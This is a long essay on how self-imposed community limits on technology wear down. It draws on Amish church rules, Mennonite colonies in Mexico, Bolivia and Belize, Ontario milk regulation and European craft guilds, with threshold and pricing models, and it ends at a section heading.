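# How Communities' Self-Imposed Limits on Technology Wear Down from Within

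## What a self-imposed technology limit is, and how a community keeps one

A self-imposed technology limit is a rule by which a community forbids its members to own, use or build a technology available to them. The best-known example is the Amish ban on owning cars. Craft guilds in early modern Europe kept certain machines out of their members' workshops. Strictly Orthodox rabbis restrict internet use, and since 2023 several companies that build advanced AI have published conditions under which they would hold back their own models. Some limits have lasted a century, while others have weakened within a few years, often because the members who had agreed to them began to work around them.

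A state ban is not a self-imposed limit, because it covers everyone in a territory, including people who opposed it, and police and courts enforce it. A people too poor to buy tractors, or forbidden to have them by a conqueror, is not limiting itself either, since the technology was never within its reach. One person's abstention also falls outside the definition. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, quotes an Amish manufacturer who wants no part of cell phones for himself or his family. That choice lasts only as long as he wants it to. It becomes a rule that somebody can break only when his church requires the same of its other members.

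### How an Amish church makes and keeps its rules

The Amish are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise adults on request rather than infants. Their churches go back to a reform that Jakob Ammann led in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children live in North America. They have no headquarters or national conference. Each church district, a local congregation of 20 to 40 households, decides its own rules. The college's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) counts 3,285 districts, 3,229 in the United States and 56 in Canada.

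The rules differ a good deal between districts. Some churches prohibit indoor plumbing, linoleum floors and even riding in vehicles, while members of others use tractors much as their neighbours use cars, according to *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* on the website Amish America. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (QOSHE, 2026) puts the number of churches at only about 2,600 and describes one in Holmes County, Ohio, that forbids smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar electricity and a religiously filtered internet. According to Nolt, oral tradition and the wish to stay in fellowship keep the rules of neighbouring districts from diverging further.

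A district's rules are called its *Ordnung*, the German word for order. They cover dress and leisure as well as technology, and they are mostly unwritten, so members learn them by practice. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, Old Order Amish churches forbid members to own automobiles, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to draw electricity from public utility lines. A few churches write some of their rules down. New settlements whose families come from several places sometimes record the contentious points, as one in Daviess County, Indiana, did in 1871.

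People come under the Ordnung only when they promise to follow it, which most do between the ages of 18 and 22, according to Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*. Rebecca Miller, in *How Do Amish Youth Prepare For Baptism?*, describes the steps from inside an Ohio church. Candidates attend nine classes on church Sundays, and at the third the bishop goes over the parts of the Ordnung that concern them. The members then vote on whether to accept the candidates, and the vote must be unanimous. On the Friday or Saturday evening before the baptism, the bishop offers a last chance to withdraw. In the Holmes County form of the vow, the candidate promises to support the regulations, to "help counsel and work in" the church, and never to forsake it. The member therefore agrees both to obey the rules and to help decide them, and they are sure to change over a lifetime.

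Amish churches make these decisions around communion, which they hold in spring and fall. The ministers meet first to settle which changes they might bring before the congregation, according to Amish America's *What Happens At An Amish Communion Service?*. The council meeting, for baptised members only, takes place two weeks before communion, and there the church reviews and affirms its Ordnung. The bishop has no text to read from, so he goes through it from memory with help from the deacon and ministers, as an Amishman in northern Indiana explained in Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?*. The father of a member in Ohio, commenting on Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church*, says that the ministers go round and each person whispers a set statement of agreement into a minister's ear. If a dispute remains open, even over one household's forbidden machine,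 the whole church may be unable to hold communion, its most important service of the season.

Who really decides is less clear than the procedure suggests. Nolt writes that bishops cannot make decisions for the church and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. But the bishop manages the agenda, and he can slow a change by putting off its ratification or let it through by ignoring it. The Indiana Amishman went further, saying that the bishop, ministers and deacon settle disputes among themselves. These men do not campaign for their positions. Members of both sexes nominate candidates, and each man with enough nominations picks up a hymnbook. The man whose book contains a slip of paper with a Bible verse on it normally serves for life, without pay, according to Elizabethtown College's *Leadership*. The congregation therefore cannot easily replace a bishop, even though he controls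 much of what it votes on.

In a talk printed in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* (2013), a Lancaster County Amishman said that individuals begin most changes, out of practical need, and that the church acts as a regulator. Change, he said, usually "slides in incrementally". According to Nolt, the burden of proof is on change, but because the formal review mostly reaffirms old custom, members have room to experiment where no custom exists yet. They may do so for months or years before the church accepts the practice or tells them to pull back.

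The movement is not all towards permission. The church at Belle Center, Ohio, once made families put away their centrifugal spinners, and later allowed them. It also once allowed small lawn tractors for pulling trailers, then took alarm at how many were out on the road and forbade them, and the owners had to sell. (Both cases come from another comment by the same father, under Amish America's page on the unwritten Ordnung.)

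The church enforces its rules in stages, according to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*. Leaders first try to change the offender's mind, and a confession ends the matter. Someone who refuses to confess goes on probation. If that fails, leaders may recommend excommunication, known as the ban, and the members vote on it. Amish America's *Amish Church (How It Works)* reports that this vote must also be unanimous. Shunning usually follows. Its forms vary, and members do not necessarily stop talking to the offender, but they may not sit at meals with them or accept goods or rides from them. The rule against rides matters especially when the offense involves a car, because a man expelled for buying one cannot then help his relatives by driving them. An offender who repents can always return. The church cannot discipline young people who leave before baptism in this way.

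### Other communities, and how far their members chose

The Amish limit on technology can fairly be called chosen, since members commit to it through adult baptism, but by then they have lived under it for nearly two decades. In *The Functionalist Problem in Kraybill's Riddle of Amish Culture*, Billig and Zook (2017) point to a concession by Donald Kraybill, the most widely read scholar of the Amish and generally an admirer, that in many ways Amish youth "do not have a real choice" because their upbringing funnels them towards membership. Leaving after baptism means estrangement from family.

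The other communities vary more widely on this point.

- **Old Colony Mennonites** are German-speaking Anabaptists with farming colonies in Mexico, Bolivia and elsewhere, many of which have forbidden cars and rubber tyres on tractors. They too baptise adults whom they have brought up under the rules.
- **Hutterites**, a third Anabaptist people, own their property in common. They buy modern farm machinery readily but restrict television and private cars. Someone who leaves normally takes no share of the colony's wealth, which makes leaving expensive.
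- **Craft guilds** were associations of master craftsmen in European towns. Theirs is the least voluntary case, because town authorities often enforced guild rules on people outside the guild, and on journeymen who had no say in them.
- **Strictly Orthodox (Haredi) Jews** follow rabbinical rulings against television and unfiltered internet access. Most are born into the community and take no vow comparable to Amish baptism, and schools can put pressure on parents by refusing their children.
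- **The kibbutz**, the Israeli commune, once put questions such as private kettles and television sets to its members' assembly. The founders had joined as adults. Their children had grown up there.
- **AI developers** publish safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company writes its own framework and, within what the law requires, can rewrite it.

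### Three gauges of erosion

A limit can change without failing. Erosion is a lasting loss in what a limit prevents, whether or not its wording changes. Adaptation is a change that preserves the community's original purpose for the limit. Telling them apart requires checking the rule's wording, what members do, and whether the purpose is still served. The Amish rule on cars is a good example because its wording is simple. Members may not own cars but, in most churches, may pay others for rides.

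On the first gauge the rule looks solid, since the ban on car ownership has held nearly everywhere. The strictest group, the Swartzentruber Amish, will ride in a car only in an emergency. There are a few exceptions elsewhere. Amish America's *The Amish & Cars (6 Surprising Facts)* mentions a small community in Kansas that lets members drive vehicles for work, and contractors in other places who own trucks that they do not drive. However, Elizabethtown College counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, and leaves out car-driving churches such as the Beachy Amish. A district that voted to allow cars would drop out of the figures, so the statement that the Amish still forbid cars is partly true by definition.

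Members' conduct has changed far more. Haley Straw, who drove Amish passengers full-time for eight years, writes in *Rules of the Road* that they relied on trains in the 1930s and on buses by the 1950s, then turned to hired vans as highways spread and bus routes closed from the 1970s. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that many Lancaster Amish ride into Philadelphia every morning to work at market stalls, often driven by a non-Amish employee. In some of the more business-minded settlements, people may use the buggy only to go to church on Sundays. Some members now order rides through Uber.

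This has met some resistance. Straw describes a handbook for Amish van passengers that lists five good reasons to hire a driver: visits to family and friends, health, business, looking for land or other essential shopping, and occasions such as funerals and weddings. She also reports a worry that too many rides amount to a "hack" around the rules. But the list is generous. Business alone would cover a daily commute, and Straw once drove eleven young men to an outdoor-goods store in Kansas City.

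Whether the limit on owning cars still serves its purpose depends on which purpose one means, because the Amish give several. One is equality. Buggies all go at 10 or 12 miles an hour and look much alike, whereas a car lets its owner show off, according to the website Peaceful Societies in its summary of a 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore. The limit still seems to serve that purpose, since riding in a hired van confers no status. Another purpose is to curb self-reliance. Nolt argues that a member who gives up ownership also gives up control and becomes indebted to somebody else, and he sees no hypocrisy in the arrangement. The inconvenience of hiring a ride is what serves this purpose. Rides are expensive, passengers usually have to book ahead, and sometimes no driver is free. Uber removes some of that inconvenience, and a Pennsylvania Amishman who uses it told Amish America how easy it was.

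The first purpose that Elizabethtown College's *Technology* gives for the rule is to keep the community in one place, because greater mobility would pull it apart. The evidence that the rule still does this is mixed. It keeps the households of a district within a horse's drive of one another, as long as people go to church by buggy. But it no longer keeps daily work local, and visiting has changed too. Straw observes that faster journeys by van also made visits shorter. Hiring rides therefore looks like an erosion of the limit in daily work, though it looks like adaptation as far as where people live is concerned.

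Billig and Zook would distrust even this assessment. Kraybill credits the hired van with building community, because it brings distant relatives together and passengers share the ride. He also explains refusals of technology as protecting community. If the van is good for the Amish, they ask, was the earlier ban on Amish taxis a mistake? On Kraybill's reasoning the ban could never be a mistake, and they wonder whether he would ever call an Amish decision dysfunctional. Their objection is a good one, and it applies to any verdict on the third gauge. If an observer works out a limit's purpose only after the change, that purpose will nearly always seem to have survived. The test is informative only if members held the purpose beforehand and some observable result, such as families scattering beyond buggy range, would count as failure.

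The gauges can give different readings because they measure different things. A workable rule has to name something neighbours can check, such as who owns the car in the yard. The rule's purpose is an effect on the whole community that builds up over years, and no single trip visibly damages it. Whether the rule serves that purpose also depends on things the church does not control, including highways, bus timetables and the supply of retired people with vans. When those change, members' conduct can change too, even if everyone still obeys the rule to the letter.

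People can also break a rule while arguably keeping to its purpose. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, repeatedly met Amish people who owned a cell phone even though their church forbade it. She concluded that they were adapting tools to their work and values rather than exploiting loopholes. She may be right, but she based this on interviews with Amish leaders, and one of her closest contacts was a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account.

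## Trade pressure: how the cost of keeping a limit rises until members give way

Amish farmers, Mennonite colonists and guild masters all sold goods to people who did not share their rules. A farmer who may not use the machine his competitors use must work longer to earn the same money, or earn less. When the competitors' machines improve, his disadvantage grows, even if his church keeps the same rules. How much disadvantage members will accept depends on what they get in return.

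### Why members accept a costly rule

Most economists of religion still start from Iannaccone's *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), which treats a religion as a club good, something that members produce together and only members enjoy. For example, the Jewish communities of early modern Europe gave their members a synagogue, a court, a school and a poor house. Each member gets more from such a community when the others contribute more. But people who contribute little still enjoy what the rest have built, and if enough of them join, membership is hardly worth having. Because devotion is hard to measure, leaders cannot easily charge members for contributing too little, but they can forbid things that would be pleasant or profitable outside the community.

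A prohibition of this kind keeps out people who want the group's benefits without the work, because they see the sacrifice as too great. It also makes life outside the group less rewarding for those who stay, so they put more of their time into the group. Iannaccone assumed perfectly rational members and still found that they could gain from strange and burdensome rules.

He later helped test the argument in a laboratory, where doctrine and upbringing could not confuse the results. In *Cooperation through unproductive costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) had each subject divide a sum of money between a private account and a group fund, and they multiplied whatever went into the fund. Everyone did well if everyone gave, but each subject did best by keeping his own money and sharing in what the others gave. Subjects could also choose which kind of group to join. In the costliest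 kind, each dollar a member kept paid out only 55 cents, and the other 45 were lost. More than half of the subjects whom the experimenters had classed as cooperators chose to sacrifice part of their private money in this way, while non-cooperators overwhelmingly refused. Members of the costliest groups gave about 85 per cent of their money to the fund, compared with 35 per cent in moderately costly groups and 15 per cent in the least costly.

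Some of that generosity came from the lower cost of giving. In a group where a kept dollar is worth 55 cents, giving it away costs only 55 cents, so even a fairly selfish member would give more there. The averages therefore reflect both how people sorted into groups and how their incentives changed. Aimone and colleagues concede that few insiders would describe their own rules in these terms. Members see the rules as tradition or truth. The theory is also open to the objection that Billig and Zook raised against Kraybill, that no rule could ever count as evidence against it.

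Iannaccone's argument implies, however, that the burden of a limit must fall mainly on what members could do outside the group, and that could turn out to be false. A gang tattoo spoils a man's chances with employers but does him no harm within the gang. Many technology limits start out this way. A church that refuses electricity from the public grid deprives its farmers of comforts and perhaps some income, but they can still farm. Once dairies accept only refrigerated milk, the same refusal makes it harder to be a dairy farmer, which is the life the church wants its members to lead. The rule then hinders the community's own way of life, and under Iannaccone's argument members have no reason to put up with that.

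### How giving way spreads

If members benefit from one another's restraint, each one's decision to keep the rule depends partly on how many others still keep it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models what happens when people decide this way. A person's threshold is the share of the group that he would have to see act before he joined in.

His main example is a riot. A hundred people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the second person to join. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet a newspaper would call the first a mob of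 radicals and the second a group of solid citizens watching a troublemaker. If F(x) is the share of people with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r.

The same reasoning applies to a technology limit. Two hypothetical communities have 100 members each. A member keeps the limit as long as b × s is at least c, where b is the benefit to each member when everybody keeps it, s is the share of members who keep it, and c is that member's own cost of keeping it. In both communities b is 100. Costs run from 1 to 100 in steps of 1 in the first community and from 0.6 to 60 in steps of 0.6 in the second. At the start everybody in both communities keeps the limit. Then a change in the outside market, such as a cheaper machine, adds the same amount to every member's cost.

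| Costs before the rise | Added to every cost | Members still keeping the limit, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 |
| 0.6 to 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 to 60 | 41 | 98, 95, 90, 81, 66, 41, 0 |

In the first community, ten members now face costs above 100, so they stop keeping the limit even though everyone else still keeps it. With 90 keepers the benefit falls to 90, which is too little for the next ten, and this continues until no one keeps the limit. The community had no slack, so even a rise of 1 would have ended the limit, though more slowly, with one member dropping out each round. Granovetter's small gap could have saved it from that smaller rise. The member with the highest cost would still drop out at 101, but if the next member's cost were 99 instead of 100, all 99 remaining members would keep the limit.

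In the second community, the same rise of 10 leads nobody to give up the limit, because the most burdened member still bears a cost of only 70 for a benefit of 100. A rise of 41 eventually destroys the limit there too, but the collapse starts slowly. After two rounds, only five of the 100 members have stopped keeping it, and an elder would still think the church was healthy.

Once every member has stopped keeping the limit, lowering the cost again does not restore it in either community. When s is zero, the benefit is also zero, so no member will bear even a small cost alone. A temporary rise in cost can therefore end the limit permanently, unless members agree to start again together.

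Real churches can resist in ways that these imaginary members cannot. They can use confession and shunning to deter members from breaking the rule. They can expel the first ten offenders, and the other 90 members will then all keep the limit, provided that the smaller church is still worth as much to them. They can also meet and change the rule before anyone breaks it. Nobody has measured b or c for an Amish district, so the arithmetic cannot predict when one will give way, but it does show why two communities with similar convictions can respond so differently to the same pressure.

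### When leaders relax the rules, and when they tighten them

The members in these examples choose for themselves, but somebody also has to decide how strict the rules will be. Carvalho and Koyama (2016) studied that decision in *Jewish emancipation and schism*. Between 1782 and 1872, European states gradually lifted the legal barriers that had kept Jews out of mainstream society. Jewish communities had closely resembled one another until then, but they responded differently. Many in Germany relaxed their religious rules, and Reform Judaism grew up there. In parts of eastern Europe, leaders added new prohibitions, which resulted in ultra-Orthodox Judaism.

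In Carvalho and Koyama's model, members divide their effort between the community and paid work outside, and can also give the community money. Leaders choose how strict to be, aiming for the largest possible total of effort and money. Strictness acts as a tax on outside earnings, since distinctive dress or diet makes it harder to do business with strangers. At full strictness, outside work pays nothing, so members put all their effort into the community and give no money. With no restrictions, members work outside and donate part of what they earn.

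Leaders gain by relaxing a limit when λ times the average k is more than 1. Here λ is what a member's full effort would earn outside, as a multiple of what that effort is worth to the community, and k is the share of those earnings that an unrestricted member donates. That share is k = β^(1/(1−σ)) / (1 + β^(1/(1−σ))), where β is the member's attachment to the community and σ is how readily private spending replaces what the community offers. If members would donate a fifth of their income, for example, leaders gain by relaxing once outside work earns more than five times what the same effort is worth to the community. Leaders of devoted members relax sooner, because devoted members keep giving when nobody makes them.

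The pattern changes when members can leave. A steady rise in outside earnings can then loosen a community's rules, tighten them, and finally loosen them again. At first, leaders ease the rules to keep less committed members. At middle incomes, the concessions needed to keep them would reduce the contributions of the most committed too much, so leaders let the less committed go and raise the demands on those who remain. At high incomes, leaders drop the restrictions and keep everyone.

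Carvalho and Koyama note that income per head in Germany was about twice that in what is now Poland, which fits their account. But Germany and Poland differed in many other ways, and the comparison rests largely on one episode. They also contrast their case with the kibbutzim, which relaxed their equal sharing of income when outside wages rose, rather than becoming stricter. A modern example of tightening comes from Israel. Berman (2000), in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, asked why 60 per cent of ultra-Orthodox men of prime working age were studying in religious academies while their families lived in poverty. Students could defer the draft, but men typically kept studying long after they were exempt. Berman argues that years without work prove a man's commitment, and that subsidising a group with such an entry requirement leads its members to sacrifice still more. Outside money can therefore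 make a community stricter, as well as draw members away from its rules.

The model fits technology limits imperfectly. In it, leaders set only one overall level of strictness, but a church can allow milk tanks and still refuse cars. Amish leaders also need their members' votes. And in the farming cases below, farming under the old rules usually paid less and less, regardless of what outside jobs paid.

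### Milk tanks in Ontario and Lancaster

In 1953, Ontario dairy farmers began replacing the metal cans they shipped milk in with electrically refrigerated bulk tanks, which a lorry could empty through a hose. The switch was voluntary at first. The Ontario Milk Marketing Board, founded in 1965, set quotas to steady the price of milk and also wanted small producers to modernise or leave. Nurse's *Regulating the Old Orders* describes how these changes affected the Old Order Amish and Mennonites.

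The pressure began with price. By early 1977 milk in cans fetched 35 cents less per hundredweight than bulk milk, and hauliers charged another 50 cents for handling it. The gap had been widening for years. In 1974 the secretary of the province's Milk Commission warned the remaining can shippers that costs would go on rising as their numbers fell, since fewer plants could receive cans properly. By 1976 less than 6 per cent of the province's marketed milk travelled in cans. The feedback is much like that in the worked example, except that most of the shippers who raised the cost by giving up cans did not belong to the churches. An Amish farmer's costs could therefore rise each year even if every member of his church kept using cans.

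Then the authorities made the change compulsory from 31 October 1977, but exempted cream. Many Old Order Mennonites carried on dairying without religious difficulty, because their churches already accepted electricity. The Old Order Amish and the stricter David Martin Mennonites did not accept it. They asked to go on using cans, arguing that their milk was as clean as anyone's. The board's general manager, Lorne Hurd, replied that milk in cans without cooling could not consistently meet health standards, and suggested that they switch to cream or hogs. Cream was a poor alternative, because most cream producers depended on government subsidies, which these churches disapproved of.

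The farmers had plenty of sympathy. Energy was short, and people wrote to the newspapers to ask why the government was forcing electricity on the one group that used none. The provincial Human Rights Commission investigated, and at a hearing in October a lawyer argued that the farmers should be free to meet the hygiene standard in their own way. But the farmers would not take the board to court. One told another lawyer that they would "rather suffer an injustice than create a fuss". Although the authorities postponed the deadline, Old Order farmers who wanted to stay in the fluid milk market would still need bulk tanks, which they could run on petrol or diesel engines.

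Some farmers accepted those terms. Others switched to producing cream or to another kind of farming, and some emigrated. The Toronto Star reported that seven Amish farmers and their families had left Waterloo County for Pennsylvania before the deadline. Two Amish brothers who farmed claimed that as many as 100 more were planning to go.

The pressure came from outside, first through prices and then through regulation. The farmers' choice of trade mattered only because it exposed them to that pressure; a hog farmer would not have had to deal with the milk board. Religion was only part of the difficulty. Nurse quotes Arnold Rupert, a small farmer, as an example of opposition beyond the Old Orders. Rupert put the price of a tank at $3,000 and a milk house at $2,000, and expected to get back about $400 if he sold up a few years later. An Amish farmer with a small herd faced the same expense in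 addition to his religious objections.

Farmers who installed diesel-powered cooling tanks still refused public electricity, but they had accepted mechanical cooling. This was an adaptation if the purpose was to avoid a connection to the grid, but a loss if it was to keep farming simple and cheap, as the protesters also argued.

The Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had faced the same question about ten years earlier. Amish America's *Amish Milk Cans (Old-Fashioned)*, drawing on Donald Kraybill's research, dates their first bulk tanks, which had agitators to keep the milk moving, to the late 1960s. The bishops bargained over the tanks, the cooling and Sunday collection, and the settlement is still visible in the county's barns. According to Amish America's *The Amish Dairy*, a special tank cools and stirs the milk, farmers use mechanical milkers, and the milkman comes on any day but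 Sunday. Kraybill's *The puzzles of Amish life* (1990) describes many odd-looking Amish rules as such bargains between tradition and modernisation.

Lancaster's Amish got better terms than Ontario's. The dairies there adjusted their collections to the Amish Sunday, while the Ontario board conceded little beyond some delay and a choice of engine. Much of the difference probably came from how many suppliers each stood to lose. Lancaster is the oldest and most densely populated Amish settlement, and a dairy that turned Amish milk away would have lost many suppliers. In Ontario hardly anybody still used cans, and the board could manage without those who did.

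The concession also did some of what the church wanted. Amish America credits mechanical milkers with helping the settlement keep a relatively high proportion of its dairies working. If the aim was to keep families on farms, insisting on hand milking and cans might have served it worse. But the tank did not protect farmers from low milk prices. Amish America's *Will Low Milk Prices Force Amish Out Of Dairying?* reports an auction at which Levi Stoltzfus Jr., aged 28, sold all 66 of his cows after three years in the business, in front of almost 200 Amish dairymen. He had a new job to start that week. More conservative Amish elsewhere still ship their milk in cans, and their limit has lasted because they accept the lower price that canned milk usually brings.

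### Diesel in the desert and steel wheels in the hills

The land can make a rule expensive to keep, just as a market or a regulator can. Old Colony Mennonites around Nuevo Casas Grandes, in the dry north-west of the Mexican state of Chihuahua, have to irrigate their fields, and colonies that refused grid power did so with diesel generators. When stricter families from Durango founded the colony of Sabinal there, several of its neighbours also rejected grid electricity and vehicles. Fast, in *Why Milking Machines?*, found that all of those neighbours had accepted both by 2009, largely because irrigating with diesel cost too much.

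Sabinal kept its limits but suffered for it. It has only seven villages because nobody settled the eighth, and Fast judged the colony barely viable. When its neighbours changed, it also lost the like-minded churches nearby. In the terms of the worked example, its costs stayed high while the benefit of associating with other strict colonies shrank.

Fast mentions the irrigation costs briefly, as background to a different inquiry. High pumping costs are a good reason to accept a power line, but they don't explain why the colonies also accepted cars. Perhaps colonies that had given way on electricity found it harder to refuse the next thing, or perhaps people already wanted vehicles and the irrigation costs settled an existing argument. Nobody forced these colonies to connect to the grid. They couldn't control the price of fuel, but the Mennonites who first came to the district in 1958 in search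 of land had chosen to settle in desert.

A community has more freedom to keep a rule that takes up its members' time than one that makes them lose the harvest. Riva Palacios and Swift, two neighboring colonies in Bolivia, share a landscape and a style of building, and Old Colony families from the same part of Mexico founded both in 1967. Swift allows milking machines that run on generators, but Riva Palacios insists on milking by hand. Agatha, a woman on Riva Palacios whose husband and older children spent an hour in the barn twice a day, thought the ban was mistaken because machines would reduce Sunday work, but her family obeyed it. Terrain and history cannot explain why the two rules differ, and Fast suggests that small distinctions like this one give each colony its own identity. Hand milking is tedious, but it evidently does not put a farm on Riva Palacios out of business.

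Once nearly everyone has dropped a costly practice, leaders may be unable to bring it back. At a service on one of the four colonies that Fast visited in Mexico and Bolivia, the preacher reminded his congregation to bring in the harvest with horses and wagons. Fast had seen tractors everywhere and nobody working the fields with horses. When she asked her host, Wilhelm Giesbrecht, about the reminder, he explained that the ministers did not want the old ways to disappear, but he clearly had no intention of complying. A farmer who went back to horses on his own would have borne the full cost without reviving the practice.

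The clearest example of terrain's effect is in Belize. Old Colony Mennonites from Mexico began settling there in 1958, first at Shipyard and Blue Creek. They allowed tractors only on steel wheels, because a tractor with rubber tyres can also be used as a car. Plasil, in *Community and Schism among the Old Colony Mennonites of Belize*, asked the Mennonites why the settlements had turned out so differently, and they told her it had nothing to do with faith. Steel wheels work well enough in Shipyard, which is almost flat, but they made farming nearly impossible in hilly Blue Creek.

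Blue Creek gave up its limits on technology in steps. Its farmers first switched from horses to steel-wheeled tractors when they realised that horses were no longer profitable. Then steel wheels proved unworkable in the hills. Those who wanted to keep the old rule were soon in the minority and moved to Shipyard. Blue Creek now has modern machinery and even its own aeroplanes, while Shipyard has kept broadly the same Ordnung for more than fifty years.

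This is nearly a natural experiment, with the same people living under the same rules on different land. But the strict families who defended steel wheels moved from Blue Creek to Shipyard, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Shipyard's long record is therefore partly due to its settlers as well as its soil. The explanation also relies on the Mennonites' own memories, decades after the event.

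Shipyard also benefited from having poor neighbours. Its farmers used old-fashioned methods but still produced more than most people around them and lived comparatively well, which Plasil thinks gave young Mennonites little reason to look elsewhere. The disadvantage of keeping a limit depends on how well the neighbours live. A farmer with a steel-wheeled tractor who is better off than his neighbours in northern Belize would be much worse off than his neighbours in Pennsylvania.

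### From farms to shops

In Pennsylvania the comparison became harder for another reason. Amish families are large, and a farmer with several sons needs several farms if they are all to follow him. The Amish population has grown enormously from only a few thousand in 1900. Meanwhile, suburbs spread into the older settlements and land prices rose sharply. Many sons could no longer afford to farm, even though Amish farmers had sold wheat, and then tobacco and milk, to outsiders for generations. From the 1970s the number of Amish businesses in Lancaster County grew faster than the Amish population, as men opened workshops or went into construction.

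Nobody ordered them to leave farming. The price of land was an outside pressure, but the size of their families and the wish to stay near them were their own. Some young couples moved away to found settlements on cheaper land, where they could keep farming. A man who opened a shop at home chose a trade that let him stay, but it brought different pressures.

An Amish dairy farmer deals with one buyer, whose requirements change once in a decade or two, so his church can consider each change separately. The owner of a furniture shop deals every week with customers who want to telephone him, see a price quickly and have the table by a certain date, and who can buy elsewhere if he cannot manage it. He also needs power for his saws, which is why Amish mechanics have worked so inventively on devices for shops. Amish stallholders who ride to Philadelphia every morning face similar pressure, since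 no horse could get them there in time. None of these demands looks like a crisis, so members are likely to settle each one at work long before it reaches a council meeting. Guild masters faced this kind of competition too, though some of them profited from the forbidden machines themselves.

In one respect, shops make a limit easier to keep. Boyer (2008) observes that the word "Amish" and a picture of a horse and buggy have become valuable on labels for goods such as furniture and cheese, because buyers associate them with honest quality. Boyer treats business and non-farm work as a new part of the Amish negotiation with the wider society, one that has gone reasonably well so far. A seller whose customers pay extra for Amish goods has a commercial reason to remain visibly Amish. But the reward probably depends on what customers can see, such as the buggy in the yard and the plain clothes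 behind the counter, and they can't tell whether there is a computer in the back office.

New trades may also change what members want, apart from what the rules cost them. At Shipyard, around the year 2000, some men began meeting to study the Bible and concluded that many of the colony's rules were human inventions. One of them told Plasil that the Bible "says nothing" about rubber tyres. The preachers excommunicated them, and eventually about twenty families were living under the ban. Most of the men were not farmers but electricians, mechanics, wage workers and unlicensed doctors. Many came from the colony's busiest village, and many could speak English or Spanish. Some were wealthy and others were poor, so Plasil doubts that money motivated them. She gives more weight to their dislike of the preachers' authority and to their contacts outside the colony, through which they had seen that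 people could live and believe differently.

In the worked example's terms, such contacts lower the benefit a member sees in the limit, even if its cost stays the same. The effect did not spread far at Shipyard. The dissenters lost their jobs and customers in the colony because of the ban, and they soon divided into rival churches. When Plasil returned in 2010, quite a few of the families had left for Blue Creek or Canada, and the great majority of the colony still kept to the old ways.

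## Unequal gains: how guild masters undid their own limits on machines

Each master in a craft guild ran a workshop and employed apprentices and journeymen, trained workers without their own shops. Many guilds limited how large a member's business could grow. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, by the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, lists the usual rules. A master could keep only one workshop, employ up to a fixed number of apprentices and journeymen, sell no more than a quota and work during set hours. He could not advertise or subcontract work to poorer masters. Many guilds also forbade innovations that might draw customers away from fellow members.

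The guilds justified these rules by appealing to equality. A town needed only so much ribbon or cloth, and if one master supplied more, the others supplied less. A cap on size shared out the work and also kept prices up. Ogilvie thinks such rules probably reduced inequality among masters, although rich oligarchies still dominated many guilds.

Masters imposed these limits on themselves only in a narrow sense. Their assemblies opened with a reading of the regulations, much as an Amish bishop goes through the Ordnung, and then punished offenders. But nobody could legally practise the trade without joining, the entry fee averaged more than a year's income, and the rules also bound journeymen and outsiders. A cap on how many workers a master could employ was therefore self-imposed, but a ban on machines in somebody else's town was not, even when guild masters had asked for it.

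### Why a cap suits most masters and hurts a few

Suppose ten masters make ribbon for a single town, and their guild limits each of them to one batch a week. The price of a batch is 30 minus the number of batches on sale, so the ten batches sell for 20 each, and each master earns 20 a week. Then someone invents a machine that costs 30 a week to run and lets one master make six batches a week. Other costs are ignored to keep the arithmetic simple.

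| Masters using the machine | Price of a batch | Income of a master with the machine | Income of a master without it | Income of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 20 | 200 |
| 1 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 195 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 140 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 35 |

The first master to break the rule triples his income, from 20 to 60. The second doubles his, from 15 to 30. A third would see his income fall from 10 to nothing, so only two masters break the rule. The other eight now earn half of what they used to, and if the guild voted, they would easily outvote the two. The two could not buy their consent either, because the ten masters together now earn 140 instead of 200.

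In the threshold model of the previous section, each member who kept the limit gave the others more reason to keep it. Among guild masters, restraint has the opposite effect because it keeps the price high. The better the other masters keep the rule, the more a single master gains by breaking it.

Only a master with capital could buy such a machine, so some masters were more tempted than others from the start. According to S. R. Epstein's *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), poorer guild masters depended on their skill for a living and opposed labour-saving machines, often together with the journeymen, while wealthier masters viewed the machines more favourably. In sixteenth-century Liège, for example, small drapers resisted improved looms because they feared that larger producers would benefit.

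A master who wanted to expand, but knew he would lose a vote, could get round the rule in several ways. The simplest was to exceed his quota and say nothing. Guilds in the larger cities mostly lacked the means to police their members, and Epstein cites evidence that officials were reluctant to prosecute employers who flouted the rules on apprentices. Inspection was also awkward because the inspectors worked in the same trade. In seventeenth-century London, one member of the gold and silver wire-drawers' guild feared for his trade secrets, so the guild's searchers agreed to keep officers who might be competitors out of his workroom.

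He could also put work out to country people, beyond the guild's reach. European industry moved steadily from the towns to the countryside after about 1500, and Ogilvie argues that producers were partly trying to escape guild surveillance. Others bought exemptions. The richest could hope to run the guild themselves or appeal to the government, which in normal times tended to let wealthier masters avoid the regulations. Town councils were more willing to side with the small masters during a slump, when unemployed craftsmen might cause trouble or leave. If the rule was eventually repealed, little changed for the large producers, who had already stopped obeying it.

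These steps did not have to come in that order, and a producer with enough money could skip most of them.

### The ribbon loom

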